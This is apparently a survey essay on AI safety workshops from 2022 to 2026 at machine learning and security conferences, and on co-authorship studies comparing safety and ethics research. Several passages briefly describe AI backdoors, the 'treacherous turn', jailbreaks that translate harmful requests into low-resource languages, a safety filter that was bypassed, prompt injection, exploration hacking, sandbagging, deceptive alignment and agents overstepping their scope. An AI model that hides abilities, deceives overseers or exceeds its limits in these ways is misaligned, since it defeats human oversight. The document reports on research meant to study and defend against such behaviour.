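Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that much safety research is motivated by x-risk but that the literature lacks a grounded discussion of it. A written analysis gives reviewers specific claims to dispute, and the sheet's questions bring out drawbacks that authors might otherwise omit. But the sample sheet for adversarial training gives an x-risk rationale to a paper that was already published, so a prize for such analyses can change how authors describe their research without changing the research itself.

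Hendrycks and Mazeika also argue that a paper need not show a direct link to a catastrophe, because accident research has found that failures in complex systems usually have many interacting causes. The argument is sound for chemical plants and aircraft, but it makes the sheet easy to complete for almost any paper on reliability. Authors can list "safety culture" as an indirect effect, and a reviewer would struggle to disprove this.

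### The Trojan Detection Challenge

The Trojan Detection Challenge, another contest at the same conference, rewarded measurable results. It was a shared task, meaning that all participants worked on the same problem so that the organisers could compare their methods. A trojan, or backdoor, makes a network misbehave only under a particular condition. Participants had to identify which networks contained trojans without knowing the conditions that triggered them. According to the ML Safety Newsletter, the prizes totalled $50,000 and the organisers deliberately made the trojans difficult to detect.

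Hendrycks and Mazeika consider trojans a small-scale model of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well while people are watching and pursues other goals once it can escape their control. One of their sample sheets covers Neural Cleanse, which searches for an input pattern that triggers the hidden behaviour and can then help remove that behaviour. They find this promising because the removal works even when the recovered pattern looks different from the original. They also acknowledge that the research could be irrelevant to existential risk if hidden functions in advanced AI are very different from today's trojans.

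The challenge had the same limitation. A high score was better evidence that a method worked than a persuasive essay was, but the score came from tests on trojans that people had planted. It could not show whether the method would find a harmful goal that a model had developed on its own during training.

### The programme and the papers

The workshop lasted seven hours and included six invited talks, two poster sessions and a panel. Sharon Li spoke about data that differ from a model's training data, Bo Li about trustworthy machine learning and David Bau about editing models directly. Dorsa Sadigh's talk on robots and David Krueger's on why specifications fail were closer to alignment. Sam Bowman's talk was called "What's the deal with AI safety?". None of the talk titles refers to systemic safety, the least familiar of the four areas to most machine learning researchers.

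The NeurIPS page lists more than 40 posters. Of the first 40, about a dozen are on adversarial attacks, corrupted training data or defences against them, and about eight are on rewards, side effects, deception or the values a system should follow. Papers on attacks also outnumbered those on alignment at the Safe Machine Learning workshop in 2019. The 2022 workshop may have had a slightly larger share of alignment papers, but the categories are loose and the difference is too small to attribute to the prizes. At least two posters, on estimating treatment effects and on a puzzle in Bayesian neural networks, have abstracts that do not mention safety.

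Charlie Griffin, Joar Skalse, Lewis Hammond and Alessandro Abate won a best-paper award, according to the University of Oxford's *Best Paper Award at recent NeurIPS Workshop*. They studied side effects, the unwanted changes a learning agent makes while pursuing its goal. Their method penalises the agent based on a measure of its impact, so that it avoids side effects but can still complete the task.

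John Burden, José Hernández-Orallo and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh took a different approach to the same problem. Their agents switched to a more cautious policy when their confidence fell below a threshold, which gave better combinations of performance and safety in two simulated environments. Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh had also helped found SafeAI.

Javier Rando and colleagues tested the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, a public image generator. They found that it was easy to bypass and that it targeted sexual images but not violence or gore. They were studying harm from a product already in use, so they did not need to make assumptions about advanced AI.

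### A second workshop on the same day

Another online workshop at NeurIPS, on Trustworthy and Socially Responsible Machine Learning, ran at almost the same time. Its website, TSRML (2022), describes harms from systems in healthcare, education and law. The organisers were concerned about discrimination against marginalised groups, leaks of medical records, and models whose decisions nobody can explain. They wanted to bring together researchers in security, privacy, fairness, ethics, game theory and machine learning, and called this a "first attempt" to bridge the gap between those communities. They distinguished their workshop from those on adversarial robustness, which they thought did not focus on social responsibility.

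The safety workshop's organisers wrote about adversaries, rare events and risks that would grow as models became more capable, while the TSRML organisers wrote about particular groups of people and harms that researchers had already documented. Both workshops covered attacks on models and the study of models' inner workings, so an author with a paper on either subject could have submitted to both.

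Their rules for authors were conventional. TSRML's *Call for Papers* (2022) recommended at most six pages, with unlimited references and appendices, and reviewers did not see authors' names.

The eight invited speakers were Mądry, Milind Tambe, Nika Haghtalab, Kamalika Chaudhuri, Been Kim, Yi Ma, Dorsa Sadigh and Marco Pavone, according to TSRML's *Schedule* (2022). Judging by their titles, four of the six contributed talks were on robustness or attacks, one was on privacy and one was on explaining models. Fairness was not in any of the titles, although it was prominent in the workshop's description. As at Safe Machine Learning, the talks covered a narrower range of subjects than the organisers had set out.

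Sadigh was the only invited speaker at both events. She spoke at TSRML 75 minutes after finishing her talk on aligning robots with humans at the safety workshop. All seven hours of the safety workshop fell within the longer TSRML programme, so people who thought of safety as preventing future catastrophes and people who thought of it as preventing present injustice had to choose between the two live programmes.

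The Workshop on Machine Learning Safety has not returned to NeurIPS under that name. Most later NeurIPS workshops with a form of "safe" in the title also named a narrower subject there, such as generative AI, agents or robots.

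## What did the workshops since 2023 cover, and whom did they bring together?

Safety workshops since 2023 have covered language models, AI agents, individual hazards such as engineered pathogens, and the evaluation and regulation of AI systems. In 2022, NeurIPS hosted one workshop for people worried about future catastrophes and another for people worried about discrimination and privacy. Several later organisers tried to bring the two groups together. Judging by the organisers and speakers at a handful of events, workshops more often connected alignment researchers with security researchers than with people who study fairness and ethics.

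### Language models

The most deliberate attempt at a joint event was the NeurIPS workshop *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)* (2023), first held on 16 December 2023. Its twelve organisers wanted to promote "fairness, equity, accountability, transparency, and safety", and invited technical papers as well as work from philosophy, law and policy.

In the six invited talks, Deborah Raji spoke on assessing harms in real use, Anton Korinek on economic disruption, Diyi Yang on culture, Yejin Choi on privacy and morality, and Andy Zou on universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get many models to ignore their safety training. Owain Evans asked whether language models can reason without writing out their intermediate steps. This matters for oversight because people can only check reasoning that they can read.

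Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach won the best-paper award for work that combined the two groups' concerns. They translated harmful English requests into languages with little training data, and GPT-4 gave usable answers 79% of the time. Translating the requests into more widely used languages worked much less often. Yong and colleagues argued that poor coverage of a language once mainly disadvantaged its speakers but now puts all users at risk, because anyone with translation software can exploit the gap.

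Another paper on the NeurIPS programme, by Swanand Kadhe and colleagues, examined a way to make a model forget part of its training data. The method is to train several models on separate portions of the data and combine their answers, so that only one model needs retraining when data must be removed. Kadhe and colleagues found that this can make the combined system less fair, and they proposed a correction to its outputs.

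The second SoLaR workshop, in December 2024, had a similar mix of people and topics. The panel included Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who warns of catastrophic risks; Margaret Mitchell, known for work on AI ethics; and Jeff Clune. The scheduled contributed talks included one on models that learn to manipulate and deceive when trained on user feedback, and another on improving fairness through the choice of examples in a prompt. However, the call for papers put submissions from philosophy, law and policy in a separate track with its own reviewers, so specialists could judge this work but the technical reviewers didn't have to read it.

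In October 2025 the series moved from NeurIPS to the Conference on Language Modeling in Montreal. At SoLaR (2025), David Duvenaud spoke about how institutions and states might seek power after AGI, and Yulia Tsvetkov spoke about the safety and ethics of language-model agents in health care. NeurIPS still had a workshop on a similar theme that year, at its Mexico City site.

Other workshops on generative models had a narrower purpose, such as Safe Generative AI and Red Teaming GenAI at NeurIPS in 2024.

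### From models to agents

The agents discussed at safety workshops from 2016 to 2019 were mostly programs that learned by trial and error, often in simulations. An agent now usually means a language model with tools that let it browse the web, run code or send messages. Such an agent can do damage directly, whereas a person has to act on a chatbot's dangerous answer before it causes harm.

NeurIPS hosted a workshop on this subject in 2024, *Towards Safe & Trustworthy Agents*, organised by Alexander Pan, Kimin Lee, Bo Li, Karthik Narasimhan, Dawn Song and Isabelle Barrass.

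MASEC, a NeurIPS workshop on multi-agent security, covered the risks that arise when many agents interact with one another and with people. Its organisers said that researchers in cyber security, AI capabilities, safety and policy had few places to share knowledge. They invited people from cyber security, AI safety and AI governance.

Song also helped organise ICLR's *Agents in the Wild*, which met in Rio de Janeiro on 26 April 2026. The organisers called it the "first dedicated venue" for the safety, security and trustworthiness of agents in the wild. The 2024 workshop had already covered safe and trustworthy agents, so the claim holds only if "in the wild" means deployed agents rather than agents in general. Topics in the call from Agents in the Wild (2026) included alignment, security, privacy, fairness, ethics and governance.

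The talks were mostly about agents' abilities and weaknesses. Wang (2026) surveyed the field in *Frontiers of Agentic AI*, and Liu (2026) covered evaluation in *From LLMs to Agents*. In *Securing Agents in the Wild*, Jain criticised the usual way of testing agents, with attacks that researchers write by hand, which take a lot of work and often fail on a different model. Jain presented a large competition between teams of attackers and defenders as an alternative. Among other things, the attackers tried to hide instructions in material an agent reads (prompt injection) and to make the agent leak data.

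ICML hosted the second edition on 11 July 2026. According to its description, the first edition received 235 submissions and its organisers expected 800 people. Three of the eight ICLR organisers stayed on, and five new people joined them. They justified a second workshop within three months by pointing to online communities made up only of agents, where agents interact with little human oversight and could create new risks by coordinating. *The Third Workshop on Agents in the Wild* will follow at NeurIPS in Sydney in December.

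On the same day as the first Agents in the Wild, ICLR hosted the similarly named *Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026), which instead covered uncertainty, reliability and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). ICML took a similar approach to ordinary errors in Failure Modes in Agentic AI, organised by Manling Li and Zihan Wang. The organisers asked researchers to define each failure precisely, find the simplest way to reproduce it, and show that a fix works. Their examples included small mistakes that build up over a long task and agents that break when a tool's interface changes.

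The titles of safety workshops also moved from models to agents. In 2023 SoLaR's title referred to language modelling. The 2024 titles at NeurIPS mentioned language models, generative AI, multimodal models and agents. By 2026 Agents in the Wild was on the programmes of all three large machine learning conferences, and the returning NeurIPS workshop on generative AI for health had added "Agentic Systems" to its title. ICML received many "agentic AI" proposals in 2026, which shows that the organisers were following the wider field.

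### Single hazards

A few workshops each dealt with one kind of harm, which gave them a reason to invite specialists from outside computer science. NeurIPS's *Biosecurity Safeguards for Generative AI* (2025) covered models that design proteins, DNA and other biological material. These models can speed up drug discovery, but the organisers feared people could misuse them to design new pathogens and toxins, and thought most of the tools lacked built-in safeguards.

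The short talks on accepted papers covered several stages at which a safeguard could work or fail. One was on filtering hazardous material out of a language model's training data, so that people who download the model can't easily restore the knowledge. Another was on removing dangerous concepts from models that generate biological structures. GeneBreaker was an attack on language models trained on DNA. A fourth paper tested "exploration hacking" in the context of biological hazards. In exploration hacking, a model avoids trying certain answers during training so that the training doesn't bring out an ability, which worries alignment researchers because it could hide what the model can do.

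The invited talks were less focused on safeguards. *Videos from NeurIPS 2025 Workshop on Biosecurity Safeguards for Generative AI* (Turner, 2026) lists recordings of four. Bengio proposed a cautious kind of AI system as a technical safeguard, Russ Altman discussed ways to reduce and govern the risks, and Peter Henderson spoke on how safety holds up when people adapt a model. Jian Ma's talk was on how cells are organised, and its title doesn't mention risk.

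For December 2026 NeurIPS has also announced a workshop in Atlanta on child safety.

### Governance and evaluation

Regulation became a workshop subject at about the same time. In 2023, NeurIPS hosted Regulatable ML, a workshop on building models that can comply with regulation. ICML followed in 2025 with a workshop on technical AI governance, which returned on 10 July 2026 with Lisa Soder and Kevin Wei as organisers. They defined the subject as technical analysis and tools that support governance, such as evaluations, safeguards and controls on who can access a model. Soder had also co-written work included in the programme of the 2024 agents workshop.

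Evaluation attracted people from both ethics and security. The organisers of the Evaluating Evaluations workshop (EvalEval) at NeurIPS in 2024 included Margaret Mitchell and Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face, and Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, according to EvalEval. Many of the papers listed in EvalEval's *Accepted Papers* (2024) reflected their interests. Hanna Wallach and colleagues argued that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem like those in social science, where researchers first have to define what they want to measure.

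The same list includes AIR-Bench, a safety test based on the risk categories in regulations and company policies, whose authors include Song and Li. Two papers criticised existing tests from safety and security research. One re-examined CyberSecEval, a test of cyber security risks. The other examined whether ETHICS, a benchmark that Dan Hendrycks had co-written, was really about ethics. So at EvalEval, people who study social harms could question the tests that safety researchers use.

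Trustworthy AI for Good, a workshop at ICML in 2026, aimed to connect AI safety research with policy and AI for social good. Terry Zhang, Zhijing Jin and Changling Li argued that safety researchers often look at what a single model can do, while people in those fields look at what models do across whole populations. They wanted improvements in individual models to benefit society, and invited policymakers and civic leaders as well as researchers.

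### Who organised and who spoke

The tables below cover five workshops from four years. For 2024, the organisers are from the agents workshop and the speakers are from SoLaR. Each person appears under the main subject of their research before the event, which is a matter of judgement. Junior organisers of Agents in the Wild appear with the senior organiser at their university. An asterisk marks people who worked mainly for a company or whose programme entry lists one.

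**Organisers**

| Home field | SoLaR 2023 | Towards Safe & Trustworthy Agents 2024 | Biosecurity Safeguards 2025 | Agents in the Wild, ICLR 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Anwar, Bowman*, Chen, Duan, Krueger | Pan | – | – |
| Adversarial learning and security | – | Li, Song | – | Jia, Potter, Song, Zhun Wang |
| Fairness and ethics | Blodgett* | – | – | – |
| Law and policy | Chan | – | – | – |
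| Biology, including machine learning for biology | – | – | Cong, Jin, Zhang | – |
| Other machine learning | Ethayarajh, Foerster, Robert Kirk, Raileanu*, Ruis | Lee, Narasimhan | Bedi, Chakraborty, Velasquez, Mengdi Wang | Crispino, Montgomery, Siu, Chenguang Wang |

**Invited speakers**

| Home field | SoLaR 2023 | SoLaR 2024 | Biosecurity Safeguards 2025 | Agents in the Wild, ICLR 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
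| Alignment | Evans | – | Bengio | One each from LawZero and the Center for AI Safety |
| Adversarial learning and security | Zou | Kolter | – | Li* |
| Fairness and ethics | Raji | Hannah Rose Kirk, Qadri* | – | – |
| Law, policy and economics | Korinek | Henderson | Henderson | – |
| Biology, including machine learning for biology | – | – | Altman, Blewett*, Cong, Ma | – |
| Other machine learning | Choi, Yang | Been Kim* | Xing* | Davis*, Liu*, Sun*, Chi Wang*, one from UC Santa Cruz |

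The tables leave out Isabelle Barrass and Sandy Yao, whose fields are unclear, and three student organisers of the biosecurity workshop. The speakers for 2025 and 2026 come from the announced programmes, which can change. For instance, NeurIPS's tentative schedule for the biosecurity workshop lists Le Cong as a speaker, although Cong was also an organiser and NeurIPS normally bars organisers from giving talks. Turner's list of recordings doesn't include a talk by Cong.

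Some placements are debatable. Alan Chan works on alignment as well as governance, and Hannah Rose Kirk has studied both bias and how to fit models to people's differing preferences. Been Kim works on interpretability, which is close to alignment. Moving these three would not change the main pattern, which is that SoLaR is the only workshop in the tables with organisers or speakers placed under fairness and ethics.

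Even SoLaR had five organisers from alignment and only one from fairness and ethics. The organisers invited speakers from beyond their own fields, and no field supplied more than two of the six in 2023.

Four of the biosecurity workshop's eight scheduled speakers were biologists or worked on biological applications, and Bengio and Henderson were the main links to AI safety and law. Alignment researchers rarely have the expertise to judge which DNA sequences are dangerous, so a workshop on a single hazard can connect them with experts they would not meet at a general safety workshop.

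Security was the main link in the agents workshops. Song helped organise the 2022 safety workshop and the agents workshops of 2024 and 2026. Li spoke at the 2022 workshop, co-organised the 2024 one and joined the panel at the 2026 one (ICLR, *The Future of Safe and Secure Agents*, 2026). The connection between alignment and adversarial learning thus depended partly on a few people who took part repeatedly.

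Companies were also more visible. Five of the eight speakers announced for Agents in the Wild had a company affiliation, compared with none of the six at SoLaR in 2023. This is a sensible choice for the subject, since agents are commercial products and companies know most about how they fail in use. But it affects which problems the talks cover. Although the call for papers welcomed work on fairness and bias, none of the announced speakers came from that field.

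### Who writes papers with whom

The guest lists of five workshops are weak evidence about whole research communities. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured the separation between safety and ethics on a larger scale by looking at who writes papers together.

The study started with 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, AI ethics and secure machine learning. It searched them for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to discard papers that matched a term but were about something else. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

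Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by dividing its number of safety terms by its total number of safety and ethics terms. A paper with only safety terms scored 1, one with only ethics terms scored 0, and anything in between counted as mixed. They labeled each author in the same way, based on all of that author's papers. Their co-authorship analysis covered the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

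The main result is that people tended to write papers with others from their own side, a pattern called homophily. Of the links between co-authors, 83.1% joined two people from the same side. Safety authors had 73.5% of their links with other safety authors, and ethics authors had 68.2% of theirs with other ethics authors. If people had chosen co-authors without regard to field, about 51% of links would have stayed within a side, given how many links each side had. So the separation is real and large among the authors the calculation covers.

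It is less clear that the figure covers the whole network. More than half of the 4,564 authors (51%) were mixed, meaning that they had used both safety and ethics terms. The three percentages fit together exactly if every link joins two safety authors, two ethics authors, or one of each:

- For every link between the two sides, safety authors have 0.735 / 0.265 ≈ 2.77 links among themselves.
- Ethics authors have 0.682 / 0.318 ≈ 2.14 links among themselves.
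- The share within a side is then (2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) ≈ 83.1%.

This sum has no place for mixed authors, so Roytburg and Miller must have either left them out or assigned each one to a side. If they left them out, the 83.1% describes the authors at the two ends and omits the larger group in the middle. Roytburg and Miller say the figure shows that four in five collaborations are between authors who work exclusively on one side, which is too strong if half of the network is missing.

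Roytburg and Miller also found that a few people connect the two sides. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58.0% of the shortest co-author chains between a safety author and an ethics author. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the labels at random, so most of the concentration arises because a few people in any field write many papers with many others.

A third measure was the share of author pairs linked by five or fewer co-authorship steps. It was 16.9% for safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% in networks with shuffled labels. It was 23.6% for pairs of safety authors but only 15.0% for pairs of ethics authors, so ethics authors were slightly closer to safety authors than to one another. This fits a fairly tight safety group and a scattered ethics group better than two closed groups.

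The labels also depend on the words authors use. Roytburg and Miller's list of ethics terms includes "responsible AI" and "trustworthy AI", which workshop organisers use for subjects as different as privacy and agent security. An author who writes about jailbreaks and calls the goal trustworthy AI would count as mixed even if they had never worked on an ethical question.

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Serena Oduro (2026) used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from the main tracks of ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found 2,182 papers on safety and 4,226 on ethics. Two-thirds of the ethics papers appeared at machine learning and language processing conferences, but only 63 of the safety papers, or 3%, appeared at the three conferences devoted to ethics and society.

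Those three conferences published only 2.5% of all the papers in the sample, so the 3% means that safety researchers published there about as often as a typical author did, not that they avoided them. It is still striking that they didn't publish there more often, since both fields claim to protect people from AI systems. The finding also suggests that a workshop at a large machine learning conference is a better meeting place than one at an ethics conference, because researchers from both fields already publish at the large machine learning conferences.

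The contents of the papers differed more than the locations. About 11% of the safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics abstracts. Silva and Oduro also found 254 papers focused on race, of which only three described racial harm in safety terms. Some of the others studied safety measures directly and showed, for example, that filters for toxic language can harm speakers of African American English, but they presented this as a problem of ethics. SoLaR's best paper of 2023 instead presented unequal treatment of languages as a safety flaw.

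Part of this contrast comes from the definitions. Silva and Oduro limited safety to the alignment, understanding and security of highly capable systems, and normally counted social bias in language models as ethics. They acknowledge this, and they measured the vocabulary of each abstract separately from its category. Their ethics category agreed closely with Roytburg and Miller's, but their safety category was narrower because Roytburg and Miller had included robustness and explainability. A study that defines safety more broadly will probably find more overlap with ethics.

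### Shared workshops and separate ones

Roytburg and Miller recommend joint workshops and conference tracks where technical researchers and social scientists have to write together, with reviewers from both sides. They argue that the two fields already overlap in subject matter, so the barriers between them are more social and institutional than intellectual. For example, interpretability and transparency both deal with models that nobody can see into, and researchers in both fields worry about how people can supervise complex systems.

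SoLaR is the best evidence in their favour, because it attracted papers that needed both kinds of knowledge and put Bengio and Mitchell on one panel. EvalEval and Trustworthy AI for Good show that the idea spread beyond one team. But SoLaR did not require co-authorship across fields, and its separate track for law, policy and philosophy in 2024 reproduced part of the division that Roytburg and Miller want to remove.

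Conference timetables, however, are evidence that most people attend a workshop in their own field. ICML held its 2026 workshops on mechanistic interpretability, technical AI governance, trustworthy AI for good, and culture and AI on the same day, from 8 am to 5 pm. The next day, Agents in the Wild ran at the same time as workshops on pluralistic alignment, on memorisation in foundation models and on what philosophers mean by "trustworthy". The organisers of each workshop wanted to connect several disciplines, but an interpretability researcher who spent the day at the interpretability workshop missed the governance one. The previous mechanistic interpretability workshop, at NeurIPS in 2025, had more than 600 attendees, so a specialised subject can easily attract enough people for its own full-day workshop.

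The two sides also disagree about priorities, and a day of talks is unlikely to settle that. Some ethics researchers hold that attention to speculative catastrophes takes money and talent away from work on harms that marginalised people already suffer. Some engineers reply that demands for justice or inclusion are hard to turn into changes to a model. People with these objections may avoid a joint workshop, so those who come were probably already open to working together.

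On balance, the view that the groups mostly attend separate workshops has more support. SoLaR was an exception among the five workshops in the tables, while the others connected alignment, security and particular fields of application. But neither co-authorship study can show whether the exceptions had any effect. Silva and Oduro excluded workshop papers, and Roytburg and Miller included only those that appeared in formal proceedings, which leaves out most NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR workshops. A direct test would check whether people who presented at SoLaR in 2023 later wrote papers with someone from the other field more often than similar researchers who did not attend.

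## How did security conferences take up AI safety?

Computer security researchers have held workshops on AI since 2008, eight years before the Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild workshop. For most of that time they studied how machine learning could catch attackers or how attackers could fool it. They took up AI safety later, mainly through attacks on language models. In 2026 the organisers of the oldest of these workshops explicitly asked for papers on alignment.

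The four leading security conferences, which researchers call the "Big Four", are the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P), USENIX Security, the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS) and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). IEEE and ACM are professional societies for engineers and computer scientists, and USENIX is an association of computing researchers and practitioners. S&P has met since 1980, according to IEEE. All four conferences publish fully reviewed papers on how attackers break into software, networks and devices, how defenders can stop them, and how systems leak private data.

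Security conferences review papers with a general security reader in mind. At CCS, any programme committee member may have to review any paper, so the chairs ask authors to write abstracts and introductions that a general security researcher can follow. Anyone submitting a paper about chatbots therefore has to explain why security researchers should care.

### AISec at CCS

The ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security (AISec) has met alongside CCS every year since 2008. It covers the use of AI against spam, malware and network intrusions, attacks on AI systems, and the private data that trained models can leak. The submission figures in the table come from ACM's *AISec '24* (2024). The numbers of accepted papers for 2023, 2025 and 2026 were counted from the workshop's programmes.

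| Year | Submitted | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| 2010 | 15 | 10 | 67% |
| 2012 | 24 | 10 | 42% |
| 2013 | 17 | 10 | 59% |
| 2014 | 24 | 12 | 50% |
| 2015 | 25 | 11 | 44% |
| 2016 | 38 | 12 | 32% |
| 2017 | 36 | 11 | 31% |
| 2018 | 32 | 9 | 28% |
| 2023 | – | 21 | – |
| 2024 | 72 | 18 | 25% |
| 2025 | – | 24 | – |
| 2026 (announced) | – | 39 | – |

AISec accepted about ten papers a year in its first decade. Submissions more than doubled between 2018 and 2024, and accepted papers more than doubled between 2024 and 2026.

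Language models account for much of the recent change. Papers whose titles referred to language models or to systems built around them made up one of the 21 accepted in 2023, four of 18 in 2024 and ten of 24 in 2025. Three of the four in 2024 used a language model as a tool, for instance to recognise the certificates of computers controlled by criminals, whereas six of the ten in 2025 were about attacks on the models or on the documents people feed to them.

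The call for papers changed more slowly at first. The organisers' 2024 list of topics, on the workshop page (ACM, 2024), included spam detection and the design of CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. It ended with the misuse of language models for automated hacking and "Safety and ethical issues of Generative AI". The 2025 call (ACM, 2025) kept those last two topics and added the security of AI agents.

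For 2026 the organisers wrote a new block of ten topics under the heading "AI Safety and Trustworthiness", as ACM (2026) lists them. Several come straight from alignment research:

- Specification gaming, in which a system meets the letter of its objective but not the intention behind it
- Scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise systems whose work is too complex for people to check directly
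- Deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while holding other goals
- Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could

The remaining topics include evaluations of dangerous capabilities, containment of autonomous agents and AI ethics. The organisers had expanded safety from one line to a whole category in two years.

The accepted papers changed less than the call for papers. The 2026 workshop, in The Hague on 15 November, will include 15 papers on AI as a tool for security and 24 on the security and privacy of AI. Its organisers have named two award winners and two runners-up. One winner uses prompt injection to defend against AI-driven hacking, and the other measures how guardrails and automated jailbreak tools leak data. One runner-up tests attacks on the memory of AI agents. All three papers study traditional security problems, with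 an attacker and a defender.

The other runner-up, *ScopeBench* by Shane Caldwell and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode, is nearer to alignment. Professional hackers who test a client's defences agree beforehand which systems they may touch. Caldwell and colleagues ask whether AI agents still respect such limits under pressure to reach a goal. The agent may cause harm by overstepping its instructions, without any outside attacker.

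### The deep learning workshop at S&P

S&P hosted its first Deep Learning and Security Workshop on 24 May 2018. The call on IEEE's *1st Deep Learning and Security Workshop* (2018) was for research on "the application of deep learning methods to computer security problems", such as recognising malware or phishing pages. But two of the three keynotes, by Ian Goodfellow and David Evans, were about adversarial examples. Dawn Song gave the third. The best paper, by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, was about audio adversarial examples, which are recordings that make a speech recogniser transcribe words the attacker has chosen.

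The workshop was popular from the start. Ciocarlie (2018), in *IEEE Computer Society Symposium on Security and Privacy Workshops Report 2018*, put its attendance at about 153. That was about half of all attendance at that year's six S&P workshops, the next largest of which had 52 people.

By 2023 the organisers presented deep learning equally as a tool for security and as a target for attackers. The call for papers on IEEE's *6th Deep Learning Security and Privacy Workshop* (2023) did not yet list safety, alignment or language models as topics, but the programme included a panel on generative AI with Wagner, Eric Wong of the University of Pennsylvania, and Dan Hendrycks, an organiser of the 2022 NeurIPS safety workshop.

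IEEE's *7th Deep Learning Security and Privacy Workshop* (2024) lists generative AI and foundation models, which the organisers added to the topics that year. In 2025 they added jailbreaks, prompt injection, toxicity, ethics, fairness and copyright. Neither year's list includes the word "safety" or "alignment", although jailbreaks and prompt injection also worry safety researchers.

Judging by its programmes, the workshop stayed small, with 21 papers in 2018, 10 in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 16 in 2025. The 2024 and 2025 totals each include six extended abstracts.

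It is not among the seven workshops that IEEE (2026) announced for that year's S&P. Two of the seven have AI in their titles. One covers protecting artworks and tracing their origin, and the other, Secure Agents for Generative Artificial Intelligence, covers agents. Attention at S&P thus moved from models to agents, much as it did at the machine learning conferences.

### SaTML, LAMPS and the NDSS workshops

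Some researchers wanted their own conference. The IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML), first held in 2023, is a full conference that publishes fully reviewed papers. Its fourth edition met in Munich from 23 to 25 March 2026. IEEE's call for that edition covers the security, privacy and fairness of learning systems, and its eight topics include "Secure and safe machine learning in practice" and fairness and interpretability. This scope is closer to that of the 2022 NeurIPS workshop on trustworthy and socially responsible machine learning than to that of the safety workshop held the same day.

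SaTML's leadership comes partly from the security workshops. Konrad Rieck was one of the two programme chairs for 2026, according to BIFOLD's *SaTML 2026 Conference Contributions* (2026). He reviewed for the first deep learning workshop in 2018 and is on the AISec committee for 2026. The other chair was Rachel Cummings of Columbia University.

SaTML also runs competitions. ACL's *Call for Participation* describes one from 2026 on backdoors in language models, in which participants had to repair a tampered model without making it worse at ordinary tasks. The Trojan Detection Challenge at NeurIPS in 2022 included identifying which networks contained a backdoor, but not repairing them. For a company that builds on a model it downloaded, removing a backdoor is a more useful skill than detecting one.

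In October 2024, CCS added a second AI workshop, the ACM Workshop on Large AI Systems and Models with Privacy and Safety Analysis (LAMPS). It is the only event in this section with "safety" in its name. Ben Zhao of the University of Chicago gave a keynote on detecting AI-generated images, which has more to do with fraud and artists' rights than with alignment.

NDSS has taken a more practical approach. The call for AISCC, a 2024 workshop on protecting AI systems with secure hardware, begins with concern about the "security, privacy, and safety" of AI. But the dangers it lists are leaked training data, adversarial examples and backdoors, which security researchers already studied without calling them safety. LAST-X, at NDSS in 2026, covers using language models to find and fix flaws in software and hardware.

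### Archival papers

Unlike most machine learning workshops, AISec does not let authors publish the same work again elsewhere. Under its 2026 call, every type of submission is archival, and papers may not overlap substantially with published work or with anything under review at a journal, a conference or another workshop with proceedings. This follows a general practice at the host conference. The call for workshops in ACM's *CCS 2018* (2018) promised each workshop its own volume in ACM's digital library.

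An AISec paper can run to ten two-column pages, plus references and a short appendix, and reviewers do not see the authors' names. Authors cannot then send the same paper to a larger conference, so they have a reason to submit finished work. AISec accepted only a quarter of submissions in 2024, so acceptance is also stronger evidence of quality than a poster at a typical machine learning workshop. SafeAI and AISafety also published proceedings, but SafeAI authors could opt out.

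This leaves fewer places to present early ideas. As a compromise, the deep learning workshop in 2024 and 2025 accepted both archival papers of up to six pages and non-archival abstracts of up to three. It asked for "forward-looking" work in the abstracts and allowed them to be submitted elsewhere at the same time. In 2024, Ant Research, the research arm of a Chinese financial technology group, funded prizes of $1,500 for the best paper and $1,000 for the best abstract. Neither prize was tied to a subject, unlike the $50,000 set aside for x-risk analyses at NeurIPS in 2022.

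Security workshops also tend to continue for more years than those at machine learning conferences, where no series is guaranteed a place each year. AISec has a standing steering committee and has never missed a year, and five of the six workshops at S&P in 2018 had been held before. A doctoral student starting work on attacks against language models can plan to submit to AISec in two years, which is harder to do with a safety workshop at NeurIPS.

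### Threat models

Security researchers usually begin with a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they can do and what they want. The AISec calls for papers from 2024 to 2026 do not formally require one, but reviewers trained in security share the habit.

The organisers of a workshop meant to join machine learning and security described three difficulties in their call for papers. There are many ways to attack a learning system, the source of its data is hard to trace, and nobody has agreed on a formal definition of what makes such a system secure. Nicolas Papernot mapped the possible threats in a 2018 AISec keynote, summarised in ACM's *AISec Proceedings* (2018), using principles that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder had drawn up decades earlier for protecting computer systems in general.

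Speakers at later workshops gave practical reasons to be explicit about threats. At AISec in 2024, Giovanni Cherubin of Microsoft discussed methods that hide individuals' data during training. Engineers design these methods to withstand any attack, then argue about how strong to make the protection. Cherubin's advice was "first consider the threats, then pick a defence", since a team that has decided which attacks matter can choose the settings and explain what they do not cover. At the deep learning workshop that year, Zhao gave an example of getting the threats wrong. Zhao's group runs Glaze, a tool that protects artists from AI systems that copy their style. Artists had downloaded it more than 2.6 million times, and running it at that scale exposed mistaken assumptions about the attackers and about what users wanted.

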